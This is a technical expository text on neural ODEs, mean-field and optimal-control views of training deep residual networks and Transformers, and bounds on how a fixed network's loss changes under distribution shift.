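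### From residual layers to a differential equation

Adding layers does not automatically help. Bonnet, Cipriani and colleagues (2021), in *A Measure Theoretical Approach to the Mean-field Maximum Principle for Training NeurODEs*, recall an experiment by He and colleagues in which a network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20 layers on the same task. He and colleagues' remedy was to let each layer compute only a change, called a residual, and add it to the layer's input:

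x_{k+1} = x_k + b(x_k, θ_k).

Here x_k is the representation of an input after k layers, θ_k are the weights of the next layer, and b is the function that the layer computes. If b = 0, the layer passes its input on unchanged, so extra layers need not do harm. He and colleagues used this design to train networks with about 1,000 layers. Most large networks now have residual layers, including the Transformers used in current language models.

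Suppose now that the network has L layers and we multiply each residual by 1/L. The formula becomes Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving the differential equation

dx_t/dt = b(x_t, θ_t).

The variable t is depth and runs from 0 at the input to T at the output (T = 1 if each of L layers takes a step of 1/L). We write s for training time. For example, if b(x, θ) = θx with θ = 0.5, ten layers multiply the input by 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.629 and a hundred layers by about 1.647, while the differential equation multiplies it by e^0.5 ≈ 1.649, so using ten times as many layers makes the error about ten times smaller. Weinan E, and independently Haber and Ruthotto, proposed this view of deep networks, and Chen and colleagues popularised it under the name neural ODE (for ordinary differential equation).

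### One set of weights for a whole population

In the training problem of E and colleagues, we choose the weights θ_t at every depth so as to minimise

∫ [ c(x_T, y) + ∫₀ᵀ r(x_t, θ_t) dt ] ν(dx₀, dy),

where x_t solves the differential equation from the starting point x₀. The function c measures the mismatch between the final representation and the label, for example |x_T − y|², and r is a penalty, usually on large weights. Control theory studies problems of this kind, in which one steers a system over time at the least cost. The weights play the role of the steering signal, or control.

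All examples share the same θ_t, so the best weights are a compromise that depends on ν, which is why E and colleagues use the term "mean-field". Training on a sample replaces ν with νₙ, and the problem becomes steering n points with a single signal.

Bonnet and colleagues rewrite the problem so that the individual examples disappear. Let ν_t be the joint distribution of representations and labels at depth t, with ν₀ = ν. The labels stay fixed while the representations move with velocity b, so

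∂ν_t/∂t = −div_x(ν_t b(x, θ_t)).

This is the continuity equation that the neurons of a two-layer network satisfy during training. The risk is the average of c over the final distribution ν_T.

### A worked example

Take one-dimensional inputs with mean zero and variance q, layers b(x, θ) = θx, and T = 1. The target is y = 2x, and the penalty is θ_t². The network multiplies every input by e^Θ, where Θ is the integral of θ_t over depth. For a given Θ, the penalty is lowest if θ_t is the same at every depth, so we need only minimise

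q(e^θ − 2)² + θ²

over a single number θ. Without the penalty, θ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 fits every input exactly, whatever the variance. With the penalty, the best θ satisfies θ = q e^θ(2 − e^θ), which gives the following values.

| Variance q of the inputs | Best θ | Factor e^θ | Mean squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.69 | 0.096 | 0.275 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 1.92 | 0.029 | 0.422 |

The rule that connects inputs to labels is the same in both populations, but the best network differs. When the inputs have four times the variance, the same error in the factor adds four times as much to the objective, while the penalty on a large weight stays the same. The best factor is therefore closer to 2.

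In this example, the best weights depend on ν only because of the penalty. If no admissible network fits every input exactly, the best weights generally depend on ν even without a penalty, because errors on more frequent inputs count more in the objective.

### Three equations for the best weights

Pontryagin's maximum principle is the control theory counterpart of setting a derivative to zero to find a minimum in calculus. To derive it here, we need to know how a small change in the weights at one depth affects the final loss.

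Let ψ_t(x, y) be the final loss of an example that has representation x at depth t and label y, if it passes through the remaining layers. As the example travels, its final loss does not change, so ψ is constant along its path. Now change the weights by a small amount δ over a short stretch of depth dt. The example shifts by ∇_θ b · δ dt, and its final loss changes by ∇_x ψ_t · ∇_θ b · δ dt. Averaging over the examples gives the gradient of the risk with respect to θ_t. With the penalty λ∫|θ_t|² dt, the total gradient is zero when the third of these equations holds:

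∂ν_t/∂t = −div_x(ν_t b(x, θ_t)), with ν₀ = ν,

∂ψ_t/∂t = −∇_x ψ_t · b(x, θ_t), with ψ_T = c,

θ_t = −(1/2λ) ∫ ∇_x ψ_t(x, y) · ∇_θ b(x, θ_t) ν_t(dx, dy).

The first equation transports the data forwards from the input, the second transports the loss backwards from the output, and the third connects them at every depth. All three are coupled because the weights determine both transports and also depend on them.

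The backward equation is backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, in continuous form. Let p_t be the value of ∇_x ψ_t at the example's current position, that is, the sensitivity of its final loss to a small shift at depth t. Along the example's path,

dp_t/dt = −(∇_x b)ᵀ p_t, with p_T = ∇_x c(x_T, y).

Backpropagation computes the same sensitivities p_t layer by layer, starting from the output. Ordinary training runs the examples forwards and the sensitivities backwards, averages p_t · ∇_θ b over the examples, and takes a small step against the total gradient. The three equations hold when these steps no longer change the parameters.

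In the worked example, an input x₀ has representation e^{θt}x₀ at depth t and sensitivity p_t = 2e^{θ(1−t)}(e^θ − 2)x₀. Since ∇_θ b is the representation, its product with p_t is 2e^θ(e^θ − 2)x₀² at every depth. Averaging over the inputs and multiplying by −1/2 gives θ = q e^θ(2 − e^θ), as before.

The conditions are necessary for a minimum but not generally sufficient. E and colleagues show that they have a unique solution if the total depth T is small enough. Bonnet and colleagues use the penalty instead, proving that for large enough λ a best choice of weights exists, is the only solution of the three equations, and changes continuously with ν. Their result requires the data to lie in a bounded region and b to be smooth, with a bound on its speed that does not depend on the weights. Layers of the form tanh(θx) qualify, but ReLU layers do not, and neither do the linear layers of the worked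 example, whose speed grows with θ.

How large λ must be depends on the data. In the worked example with penalty λθ², the second derivative of the objective is at least 2λ − q, so the objective is convex whenever λ ≥ q/2. Bonnet and colleagues report that training became unstable when the penalty was too weak in their experiments on classifying points in the plane.

### A distribution of neurons in every layer

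So far each layer has had one set of weights. Jabir, Šiška and Szpruch (2019), in *Mean-Field Neural ODEs via Relaxed Optimal Control*, give each layer a distribution of neurons instead. Let φ(θ, x) be the contribution of a neuron with parameters θ, now a vector of the same size as x, and let m_t be the distribution of neurons at depth t. The layer moves an input with velocity

b(x, m_t) = ∫ φ(θ, x) m_t(dθ).

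Together, the m_t form one distribution m over pairs of depth and parameters, so the risk is again a function R(m, ν) of two distributions. Reordering neurons within a layer doesn't change the network's output, but moving them between layers can. Training changes a neuron's parameters but not its depth.

The role of g(θ) in the two-layer theory, the effect on the risk of adding neurons at θ, passes to one function per layer:

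g_t(θ) = ∫ p_t · φ(θ, x_t) dν,

where x_t and p_t are the representation and the sensitivity of each example. For a two-layer network with the squared error, the sensitivity is 2(f(x) − y), which gives back the earlier formula. Jabir and colleagues add an entropy term, λ times the relative entropy of m_t with respect to a fixed prior distribution, averaged over the layers. They show that the matching training process is noisy gradient descent in every layer at once and that the objective never rises along it. At a minimum, m_t is proportional to the prior density times exp(−g_t/λ). The layers interact because g_t depends on the data that arrive from the layers before it and on the sensitivities that return from the layers after it.

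With more layers, R is no longer convex in m. The two-layer proof used the fact that pooling the neurons of two networks averages their outputs. In a deep network, pooling averages the velocities in each layer, and the pooled network's output can be very different from the average of the two networks' outputs.

Suppose the inputs are points x in the plane and the target is −x. One network rotates every input clockwise through half a circle, and another rotates it anticlockwise through half a circle. Both output −x, so both have zero loss. If we combine their neurons in every layer, taking half from each network, the two velocities cancel everywhere and no input moves. The combined network therefore outputs x, and its squared error is 4|x|².

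Daudin and Delarue (2026), in *Genericity of Polyak-Lojasiewicz Inequalities for Entropic Mean-Field Neural ODEs*, attribute the loss of convexity to the repeated application of a nonlinear activation function. In the rotation example, each layer is linear in x, so repetition is enough to lose convexity even without the nonlinearity. The entropy term is still convex in m, but whether it makes the whole objective convex now depends on its strength.

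### What researchers have proved about training

The two-layer proof of exponential convergence uses convexity in m to bound the excess loss by a relative entropy, so it fails without convexity. Proofs for deep networks need another way to exclude bad resting points.

A strong enough regulariser can guarantee that training converges to a unique minimiser. Jabir and colleagues assume that the negative logarithm of the prior density is strongly convex, with constant κ, and that the gradient of g_t changes at a rate of at most C when a neuron moves or when m changes in the Wasserstein distance. If λκ > 2C, the objective has a unique minimiser. During training, the squared distance to this minimiser, summed over the layers, shrinks exponentially from any start, at a rate that does not depend on the number of parameters per neuron. The conditions on φ exclude the ordinary neuron a σ(w · x) with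 an unbounded output weight a, because its slope in w grows with a.

A regulariser this strong also changes the solution. Jabir and colleagues say that a large λ imposes a strong prior on the weights, and they compare the result with lazy training, in which the distribution of the neurons barely changes. The effect is mild in the worked example, where the best factor at the threshold λ = q/2 is 1.83 instead of 2. For a real deep network, C can be large, and then λ must be large too. Daudin and Delarue report that Isobe proved a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality using a strong penalty on the size of the weights instead of the entropy.

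According to *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* (2024), gradient flow in the mean-field limit converges exponentially to a global minimiser without a regulariser if the initial risk is small enough. Earlier results without regularisation showed only that if training converges, it converges to a global minimiser. The proof measures the distance between two networks layer by layer, as gradient descent implicitly does, and establishes a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.

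The worked example shows why the starting loss matters. Without a penalty, the loss is q(e^θ − 2)², and its squared slope is 4q e^{2θ} times the loss. This factor is at least 4q when θ ≥ 0, but at θ = −4 it is about 3,000 times smaller than at θ = 0, so training there is extremely slow. A run whose starting loss is at most q starts with θ ≥ 0. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so θ stays at or above 0 and the loss falls exponentially.

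Daudin and Delarue point out the main limitation, which is that the constant in the inequality gets worse as the number of training examples grows, because the gradient must correct the errors on all examples at once. This is harder when there are more examples and some of them are similar. The theorem therefore mainly concerns small samples that the network can fit almost perfectly. They also cite a result of Lu and colleagues that, without regularisation, every local minimum is global, though it is unclear whether one exists. Daudin and Delarue's theorem holds for any λ > 0 and for most data distributions, but gives the inequality only near the best network.

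Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, prove convergence for networks of finite width by using the noise itself. Their theorem has the following assumptions:

- The network is an ordinary feedforward network without residual connections. It has a fixed number of hidden layers, all of the same width N, and one output.
- The activation function is bounded, is zero at zero, and has bounded first and second derivatives. The tanh function qualifies. All hidden layers except the last may also use some unbounded functions, such as GELU, but not ReLU.
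- All n inputs have the same length, and the labels are bounded.
- The inputs are separable, in the sense that the matrix of similarities between their first-layer features under random weights has no zero eigenvalue.
- Training minimises the squared error by continuous-time Langevin dynamics, with constant noise of the same strength in every direction. The weights start from a Gaussian distribution, and the penalty on their squares matches that distribution.

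The penalty and the noise alone would leave the starting distribution unchanged, so only the loss drives the weights away from it. The second law of thermodynamics then limits how far the distribution of the weights can be from the starting one at any later time. An event that is rare enough at the start therefore stays rare throughout training. Tsipory and colleagues apply this to the event that the neural tangent kernel, evaluated on the training examples, has a very small eigenvalue, which would mean that some combination of errors has almost no effect on the gradient. They show that this event is exponentially unlikely at the start if the network is wide, so it remains unlikely during training even if the weights move far.

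The expected loss then falls exponentially to a positive floor. For deep networks with a standard parameterisation, the floor is roughly n² times the noise strength, plus a term that is tiny if N is large enough. A low floor requires weak noise, but weak noise gives less control over the kernel, so the network must be wider. For a fixed target loss, the required width is of order n³, up to logarithms, which is a billion neurons per layer for a thousand examples if we ignore the constants. An earlier proof for deep networks without noise requires a width of only about n², but it relies on the weights staying close to their initial values.

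Tsipory and colleagues prove convergence to zero loss only for networks with one hidden layer, and with probability below one, if the noise stops at a suitable moment. Their theorem does not rule out lazy training. They tested for it in an experiment with one hidden layer, where the network's derivatives with respect to its weights changed direction substantially under noise. They could not extend the proof to the mean-field scaling, and they note that ordinary networks with that scaling may barely train beyond two or three layers.

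### Real depth and width

The continuous theory describes a network with infinitely many layers and infinitely many neurons in each. A typical real layer has only about as many neurons as its representation has dimensions. Earlier work bounded the gap between a finite network and this limit by a term of order 1/L + 1/√M, where L is the number of layers and M is the number of neurons per layer. This bound is useless when layers are narrow, no matter how deep the network is.

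Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, improves it to order

1/L + 1/√(LM)

after a fixed number of gradient steps, with high probability. The number of neurons in the whole network, LM, replaces the number in one layer. Depth alone is therefore enough to reach the limit, even with a single neuron per layer.

The reason is that the neurons start out independent across layers as well as within them. Over a short stretch of depth, the representation x_t passes through many layers but hardly changes, so the layers' random contributions average out. A forward pass thus behaves like a numerical solution of dx_t/dt = ∫ φ(θ, x_t) m_t(dθ) that estimates the integral by sampling. The first error term comes from the step length and the second from the sampling. Chizat compares this to stochastic gradient descent, where 1/L is the learning rate and M is the batch size. Once training starts,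 the neurons are no longer exactly independent, and most of the proof shows that they stay nearly so.

Chizat trained networks of tanh neurons on ten random examples in ten dimensions and measured their error relative to the limit after 100 steps, when training was nearly complete. For L layers of M neurons each, the error closely followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM). With 100 neurons in total, this formula gives an error of about 0.024 for 100 layers of one neuron and about 0.037 for 10 layers of 10 neurons, so the deeper network is closer to the limit.

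The theorem assumes smooth neurons with bounded slopes, bounded inputs and independent starting weights with light tails. Its constants depend on the training time and on the dimension D of the representation. For ordinary neurons, Chizat gives a separate bound of order 1/L + √(D/(LM)), which requires M to be at least of order D and the gradients to be clipped. The bound is small when the total number of neurons is much larger than D, as it usually is in deep networks. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) also lets D grow, which adds an error of order 1/√D.

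The scale of the residuals determines which limit a network approaches. In the theorem above, each neuron's contribution carries a factor 1/(LM), and the neurons move substantially during training. If the factor is much larger, random starting weights dominate the forward pass and each neuron needs to move only a little, so every layer becomes approximately linear in its weights. Chizat calls this the lazy ODE regime. Some earlier work on very deep networks recommended a factor of order 1/√L for the whole layer, which leads to this regime. Chizat cites experiments from 2025 that suggest it performs worse.

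These bounds concern only the distance between a finite network and its limit, so they do not imply that either reaches a low loss. They hold for a fixed number of steps, with constants that may grow with that number. They still make the continuous equations a credible model of practical networks. Chizat extends the argument to Transformers, where the units of an attention layer are its attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the others.

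### A Transformer trained as a control problem

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, built a model on the control problem and called it OT-Transformer. They take a stack of Transformer layers and use the whole stack as the velocity b. An input passes through the same stack repeatedly, 8 to 20 times in the experiments, and each pass moves its representation by one small step. The training objective is the usual loss plus

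(λ/2) ∫₀ᵀ |b(x_t, t)|² dt,

averaged over the examples. This term penalises the speed of the representations instead of the size of the weights. Kan and colleagues take it from optimal transport, where the least total squared speed needed to move one distribution onto another gives the squared Wasserstein distance W₂. The best paths are then straight lines at constant speed.

The choice of penalty affects how the best network depends on the data. If the weights in the worked example with q(e^θ − 2)² can vary with depth, and the penalty is on the squared speed instead of θ², the best path has the form x_t = (1 + ct)x₀ and the objective is q(c − 1)² + qc². Both terms are proportional to the variance q, so for every q the minimum is at c = 1/2 and the output is 1.5x₀.

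Kan and colleagues compared their model with standard Transformers on seven tasks. The standard models were a Set Transformer for classifying 3D shapes, Vision Transformers for the two image tasks, a six-layer Transformer for judging film reviews, and the language models nanoGPT and GPT-2 for text generation. The table gives test accuracy for the first four tasks and final test loss for text generation, where lower is better. The parameter counts for the first four tasks cover only the Transformer layers.

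| Task | Standard model | Repeated stack, no penalty | Repeated stack with penalty | Parameters, standard → repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes (ModelNet40) | 86.6% | training failed | 89.3% | 0.86M → 0.65M |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 93.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 93,000 → 18,000 |
| Photos of cats and dogs | 77.6% | 78.2% | 79.0% | 1.77M → 1.48M |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 83.9% | 82.7% (tiny penalty) | 84.6% | 4.74M → 2.37M |
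| Shakespeare by character (nanoGPT) | 2.68 | – | 1.44 | 10.65M → 6.16M |
| Shakespeare by word (GPT-2) | 5.18 | – | 4.96 | 123.7M → 123.7M |
| Web text, 9 billion tokens (GPT-2) | 3.21 | – | 3.03 | 123.7M → 123.7M |

The model with the penalty did better on every task, and on five of them it had fewer parameters. The clearest benefit of the penalty was stability. Without it, gradients exploded on the 3D shapes and the film reviews. For the film reviews, Kan and colleagues therefore used a tiny penalty, λ = 0.001, to estimate how an unregularised model would perform.

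Several of the gains in the table owe less to the control problem than they appear to. On MNIST, the standard model has a single attention layer with one head. Passing the input through such a layer 20 times accounts for 3.8 of the 4.1 points gained, and the penalty adds the other 0.3. On the cats and dogs task, the table gives scores from the end of training. The best scores during training were 79.3% for the standard model and 79.5% for the new one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The 46% reduction in loss on Shakespeare by character also compares final losses, so it may be largely due to overfitting by the standard model, which stopping earlier would have reduced. The results on 3D shapes are stronger evidence because the best scores also differed, at 87.4% for the standard model and 89.9% for the new one. On web text, the largest test, the loss fell by 5.6%, but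 Kan and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs.

A model with fewer parameters can still need more computation. A stack that processes each input 8 to 20 times needs several times as much computation per prediction as a stack of similar size that runs once. Kan and colleagues expect that fewer steps may be enough, because the ideal paths are straight, but they leave this to future work. An older design, which gives each Transformer layer its own differential equation, scored 75.6% on the cats and dogs both with and without the penalty, below the standard model. Kan and colleagues suggest that the jump from one equation to the next makes the paths less smooth and works against the penalty.

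Kan and colleagues also prove that the best velocity field is unique exactly when λ > 0. If λ > Tω², where ω is the largest factor by which the output layer stretches a vector, a small change in the input changes the output by at most a bounded multiple of that change. Both results concern an ideal problem in which b can be any velocity field, not just one that a given Transformer can produce. The second also requires a loss that is convex in the final representation, which excludes the Set Transformer. With the values from the MNIST experiment, T = 1 and λ = 0.01, ω must be below 0.1, which is a tight limit on the output layer. The proof analyses the paths separately for each target output, and the bound includes the difference between the targets of two examples. A network in use does not know the target, so the theorem does not directly guarantee that the trained Transformers are robust.

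## What happens to a fixed network's loss when its inputs change

If a small change in an input changes a network's output only a little, a small change in the data distribution should not raise its loss by much. To find out how much, we keep the trained network m fixed and replace ν with a new distribution ν′. Retraining on ν′ would change the result, but many networks are used for years without retraining.

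### Changing how often examples occur

The risk is linear in ν, so the effect of reweighting is simply

R(m, ν′) − R(m, ν) = ∫ ℓ(m, z) (ν′ − ν)(dz).

A fixed network's risk is its average loss over the input distribution, so it changes exactly linearly with that distribution, however large the change. Suppose a network that reads X-rays has an average loss of 0.1 on patients under 60 and 0.4 on older patients. If the share of older patients rises from 30% to 60% and the average loss in each group stays the same, the risk rises by 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.09, from 0.19 to 0.28.

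Let r(z) be the factor by which the frequency of example z changes, which is 2 for the older patients and 4/7 for the younger ones. The change in risk is ∫ (r − 1) ℓ dν. Because r averages 1 over ν, this is the covariance between r and the loss. The risk therefore rises if the examples that become more common have above-average losses. If r is uncorrelated with the loss, the risk stays the same, even when the reweighting is drastic.

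We can also estimate the new risk from old labelled examples by averaging their losses, each weighted by its ratio r. This method, called importance weighting, becomes unreliable when a few examples have very large weights, because they dominate the average.

### Moving the inputs

Now move each input from x to x + εv(x, y). By the rule for moving mass, for small ε,

R(m, ν′) − R(m, ν) ≈ ε ∫ ∇ₓℓ(m, (x, y)) · v(x, y) ν(dx, dy).

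The gradient ∇ₓℓ is the sensitivity that backpropagation computes at the first layer. For the squared error it equals 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), and for a two-layer network ∇f(x) = ∫ a σ′(w · x) w m(da, dw).

For the network f(x) = 2x and the example x = 1, y = 1.5, the error is 0.5 and the gradient of the squared error with respect to x is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2, so increasing x by 0.1 should raise the loss by about 0.2. The true increase is 0.24, from 0.25 to 0.49. If the label were 2, the network would fit the example exactly and the gradient would be zero. The loss would then rise with the square of the shift, to 0.04. The absolute error |f(x) − y| would instead rise in proportion to the size of the shift.

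If moving the inputs raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others, the changes partly cancel. The first-order change is at most the root mean square of the gradient times the root mean square distance that the inputs move. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) propose an average gradient of this kind as a measure of a network's robustness. Computing this measure requires no search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

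### Lipschitz constant times Wasserstein distance

For larger changes we can use a bound. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the largest ratio between a change in the loss and the distance between the two examples that produce it. For any transport plan γ between ν and ν′,

|R(m, ν′) − R(m, ν)| = |∫ (ℓ(m, z′) − ℓ(m, z)) γ(dz, dz′)| ≤ L ∫ ‖z − z′‖ γ(dz, dz′).

The transport plan with the smallest average distance bounds the change in expected loss by L · W₁(ν, ν′). If the inputs move but each keeps its label, L only needs to bound how fast the loss changes with x, and the average distance the inputs move can replace W₁.

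The bound is exact if the loss rises at the rate L along every path that mass takes. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), some distribution within a given distance comes arbitrarily close to the bound if the loss keeps rising at a rate close to L far from the data. Such a distribution can be produced by moving a tiny share of the mass very far. Real shifts rarely look like this, and the bound can be loose for them.

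One reason the Lipschitz bound on the change in loss can be loose is that the loss may be steepest where there are no data. Let f(x) = 10 max(x − 1, 0), let every label be 0, and use the absolute error, so that the loss has Lipschitz constant L = 10 in x. If the inputs are 0 and 0.5 and both move right by 0.1, the loss stays at zero, but the bound allows an increase of 10 × 0.1 = 1.

The direction in which the inputs move also matters. Suppose a linear network f(x) = w · x takes images of 10,000 pixels, and we add independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every pixel. The noise has a length of about 10, so if the images are far apart, W₁ is about 10 and the bound on the average absolute error allows an increase of 10|w|. The output changes by only about 0.08|w| on average, less than a hundredth of the bound, because random noise is usually almost perpendicular to w.

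Estimating the distance from samples adds error, because even two samples from the same distribution are some distance apart. In d dimensions, this distance shrinks only like N^(−1/d) as the sample size N grows. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) corrects for this by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the squared distance between the halves, which is due to sampling alone. In the paper's simulations with Gaussian data in 70 dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance, while the usual one was far too high.

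For the squared error on unbounded inputs, the bound is often uninformative because L is infinite. Even a finite L is difficult to find, since computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*, 2025). *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) replaces L with the 99th percentile of the gradient's length over held-out examples. The result is smaller and computable, but it may no longer be a bound. In the example with f(x) = 10 max(x − 1, 0), the gradient is zero at both inputs, so the percentile is zero, but moving both inputs right by 1 raises the average loss to 2.5.

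Anjidani and colleagues used the percentile in a score that predicts which updates to an image classifier will harm its performance on the original data. Across 20 candidate updates, the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true harm. Because the score also includes the average distance between the old and new networks' outputs, and all 20 candidates had trained on the same kind of shifted data, the experiment provides little evidence about the Lipschitz term. A simpler score based on the network's confidence separated harmful from harmless updates almost as well.

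### Covariate shift and a changed label rule

We can split ν into the distribution of the inputs and a label rule, which gives the distribution of labels for each input x. If each input has only one possible label, the rule is a function y = g(x).

Reweighting the inputs multiplies the weight of all examples with the same x by the same factor, so the mix of labels at each x stays the same. Researchers call a change in the input distribution that leaves this mix fixed *covariate shift*, and a change in the mix at a given x *concept shift*.

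Shifting inputs while keeping their labels generally changes the relation between input and label. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and y = x, so the network f(x) = x has zero loss. If we shift every input right by 0.1 and keep the labels, the new data obey y = x − 0.1, and the network's squared-error loss rises to 0.01. If we instead draw new inputs uniformly between 0.1 and 1.1 and label them by y = x, the loss stays at zero. The two new data sets have the same input distribution, so that distribution alone cannot determine what happens to the loss.

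If the input density is smooth, slightly shifting the inputs, considered without their labels, is equivalent to reweighting them. But the labelled examples lie on the curve y = g(x), and shifting x while keeping y fixed moves them off the curve, which reweighting cannot do.

The brighter scanner at the second hospital could cause either kind of change. If brightness indicates bone density, an image that indicated dense bone at the first hospital may indicate ordinary bone at the second, so the rule from images to diagnoses has changed. If brightness is irrelevant to the diagnosis, the rule should give an image and its brighter copy the same label, so the new scanner causes only covariate shift.

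The Lipschitz bound holds when inputs move but keep their labels. Anjidani and colleagues state it for covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays fixed and a label can change with its input, but their proof holds the label fixed while x moves. The bound can therefore fail under covariate shift. Let every input be 0, let y = x, and let the network output 0 everywhere. If every input changes to 1 under the same rule, every label also changes to 1, and the absolute error rises from 0 to 1. For a fixed label, the loss doesn't depend on x, so its Lipschitz constant in x is zero and the bound on the increase is also zero.

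Chen and Xia prove a bound that includes the missing term. They pair old inputs with new ones by a transport plan, with a small entropy term to make the plan unique. The new risk is then at most

R(m, ν) + (slope of f) × (slope of ℓ in the output) × C + (slope of ℓ in the label) × D.

C is the transport cost, and D is the average distance between the label distributions at paired inputs. The slopes are Lipschitz constants. In the example above, the slope of f is 0 and D is 1, so the bound is 1, which is exact.

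Chen and Xia call D a concept shift, but D also includes the variation of a fixed rule between paired inputs, which is why it is 1 in this example although the rule did not change. This affects how to interpret their enzyme experiment. They used about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families, training a network on 60 families to predict the temperature at which an enzyme loses its shape and testing it on the other 120. The bound followed the test error closely and D was large, so they conclude that a difference in the label rule between families caused the poor predictions. However, a single rule that varies steeply with the input could also produce a large D.

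### A perfect network, an empty region and noisy labels

If a network equals the true rule g everywhere and the labels have no noise, its loss is zero after any covariate shift, even one into a region the training data never covered. The Lipschitz bound is still positive, so it is loose here. But if the inputs move by v and keep their labels, the squared error becomes the average of (g(x + v) − g(x))², which is positive unless the moves leave the value of g unchanged. The network still equals g, and the loss measures how far the new data depart from g.

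In practice nobody can check that a network fits the rule everywhere. If all training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy y = x, the data fit the rules y = x and y = |x| equally well. At x = −1, the network f(x) = x has a squared error of 0 under the first rule and 4 under the second. Chen and Xia show that, in general, the distribution of labels given x is arbitrary wherever the training distribution has no mass, so the data cannot show whether the rule has changed there. Importance weighting also fails there, because there are no old examples to reweight.

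*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* assumes that the true rule and the network are both Lipschitz, with constants K and K_f. The average absolute error on new inputs is then at most the training error plus (K + K_f) times W₁ between the old and new inputs. For y = |x| and f(x) = x, both constants are 1, so moving all inputs from 0 to −1 gives a bound of 2, which equals the actual error. But K is a property of the unknown rule, and no sample can confirm it in a region without data.

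*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that may refuse to give an answer. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, and looks for combinations of a set of features that are much larger on the new inputs than on the training inputs. It refuses if it finds one, or if any new input lies outside the ball that contains the training data. A function can be near zero on all training inputs and large on new inputs in a region with no training data, and the test is designed to find such functions.

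If the learner accepts, then with high probability its root mean squared error on the new data is at most

(lowest training error of any network in the class) + (lowest sum of training and new error of any single network) + ε.

This guarantee holds without any assumption on the new inputs, but the labels must be bounded or have controlled tails. The second term is large if no single network fits both data sets, so the guarantee is weak exactly when the rule relating inputs to labels differs between them. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and suitable bounded training data, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. However, it returns a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and the guarantee does not apply to a network trained by gradient descent.

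If some inputs have noisier labels than others, covariate shift can change even a perfect network's loss. Let y = g(x) plus noise with mean zero and variance s²(x). The average squared error at x is (f(x) − g(x))² + s²(x), so a network with f = g still has an average loss of s²(x) there. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 for clear images and 0.3 for blurred ones. If the share of blurred images rises from 20% to 50%, this network's loss rises from 0.14 to 0.20, which is the lowest any network could achieve on the new inputs. If the inputs themselves are altered but keep their labels, each example also keeps its noise, so the noise's contribution to the risk stays the same as long as the alterations don't depend on the noise.

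Noise also makes it possible to change the rule by reweighting. If half the examples at some x have label 1 and half have label 0, doubling the frequency of those with label 1 raises their share to two thirds. With noisy labels, reweighting preserves the rule only if the weights depend on the input and not on the label. With noise-free labels, reweighting cannot change the rule, because each input has a single label.

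A network that has memorised noisy training labels has zero loss on every reweighting of its training sample, so the covariance formula gives zero change for any shift. This is correct for the sample, but predicting the risk on new examples requires losses on held-out data.

### Adding noise to the inputs

Engineers sometimes add random noise to the inputs during training to improve generalisation. The noise moves each input at random but leaves its label unchanged, and we can calculate the effect on the squared error.

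Let the noise ξ be Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² in each coordinate, independent of the example. For a linear network f(x) = w · x, expand the square and average over ξ:

Suppose a linear model with fixed weights w predicts y from x, and noise ξ with mean zero and covariance τ²I is added to x. The model's expected squared error over the noise is E (w · (x + ξ) − y)² = (w · x − y)² + 2(w · x − y) w · E[ξ] + E[(w · ξ)²] = (w · x − y)² + τ²|w|², so the noise raises the expected loss by τ²|w|².

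The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The gradient of f is w, so adding noise is exactly equivalent to adding the penalty τ²|∇f|².

Take one-dimensional inputs with mean zero and variance 1, the rule y = x, and τ² = 0.25. A network with slope w has the noisy loss

(w − 1)² + 0.25w².

The slope w = 1 fits the clean data perfectly but has a loss of 0.25 on the noisy inputs. Setting the derivative 2(w − 1) + 0.5w to zero gives the best slope for the noisy inputs, w = 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The noise therefore lowers the best slope from 1 to 0.8 and raises the minimum loss from 0 to 0.2. On clean inputs, a slope of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04.

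The new slope is lower because the relation between input and label has changed. A noisy input of 2 is more likely to come from a smaller x with positive noise than from a larger x with negative noise, because larger values of x are rarer. If x is also Gaussian, the labels at a noisy input x̃ have mean exactly 0.8x̃ and variance 0.2. If the labels instead followed y = x at the noisy inputs, the best slope would remain 1 and the lowest loss 0. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the changed relation as the original target smoothed by the noise. This is accurate where the inputs are spread evenly, but where their density varies, the average gives more weight to denser areas.

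For a nonlinear network, we expand f to second order:

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Write Δf for the sum of its diagonal entries. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives

E (f(x + ξ) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + τ²|∇f(x)|² + τ²(f(x) − y) Δf(x).

The last term involves curvature and can be negative, in which case noise may lower a fixed network's loss. For example, let f(x) = x² − 1 and take a data point with x = 0 and y = 0. The clean loss is 1, and the noisy loss is 1 − 2τ² + 3τ⁴, which is smaller for weak noise.

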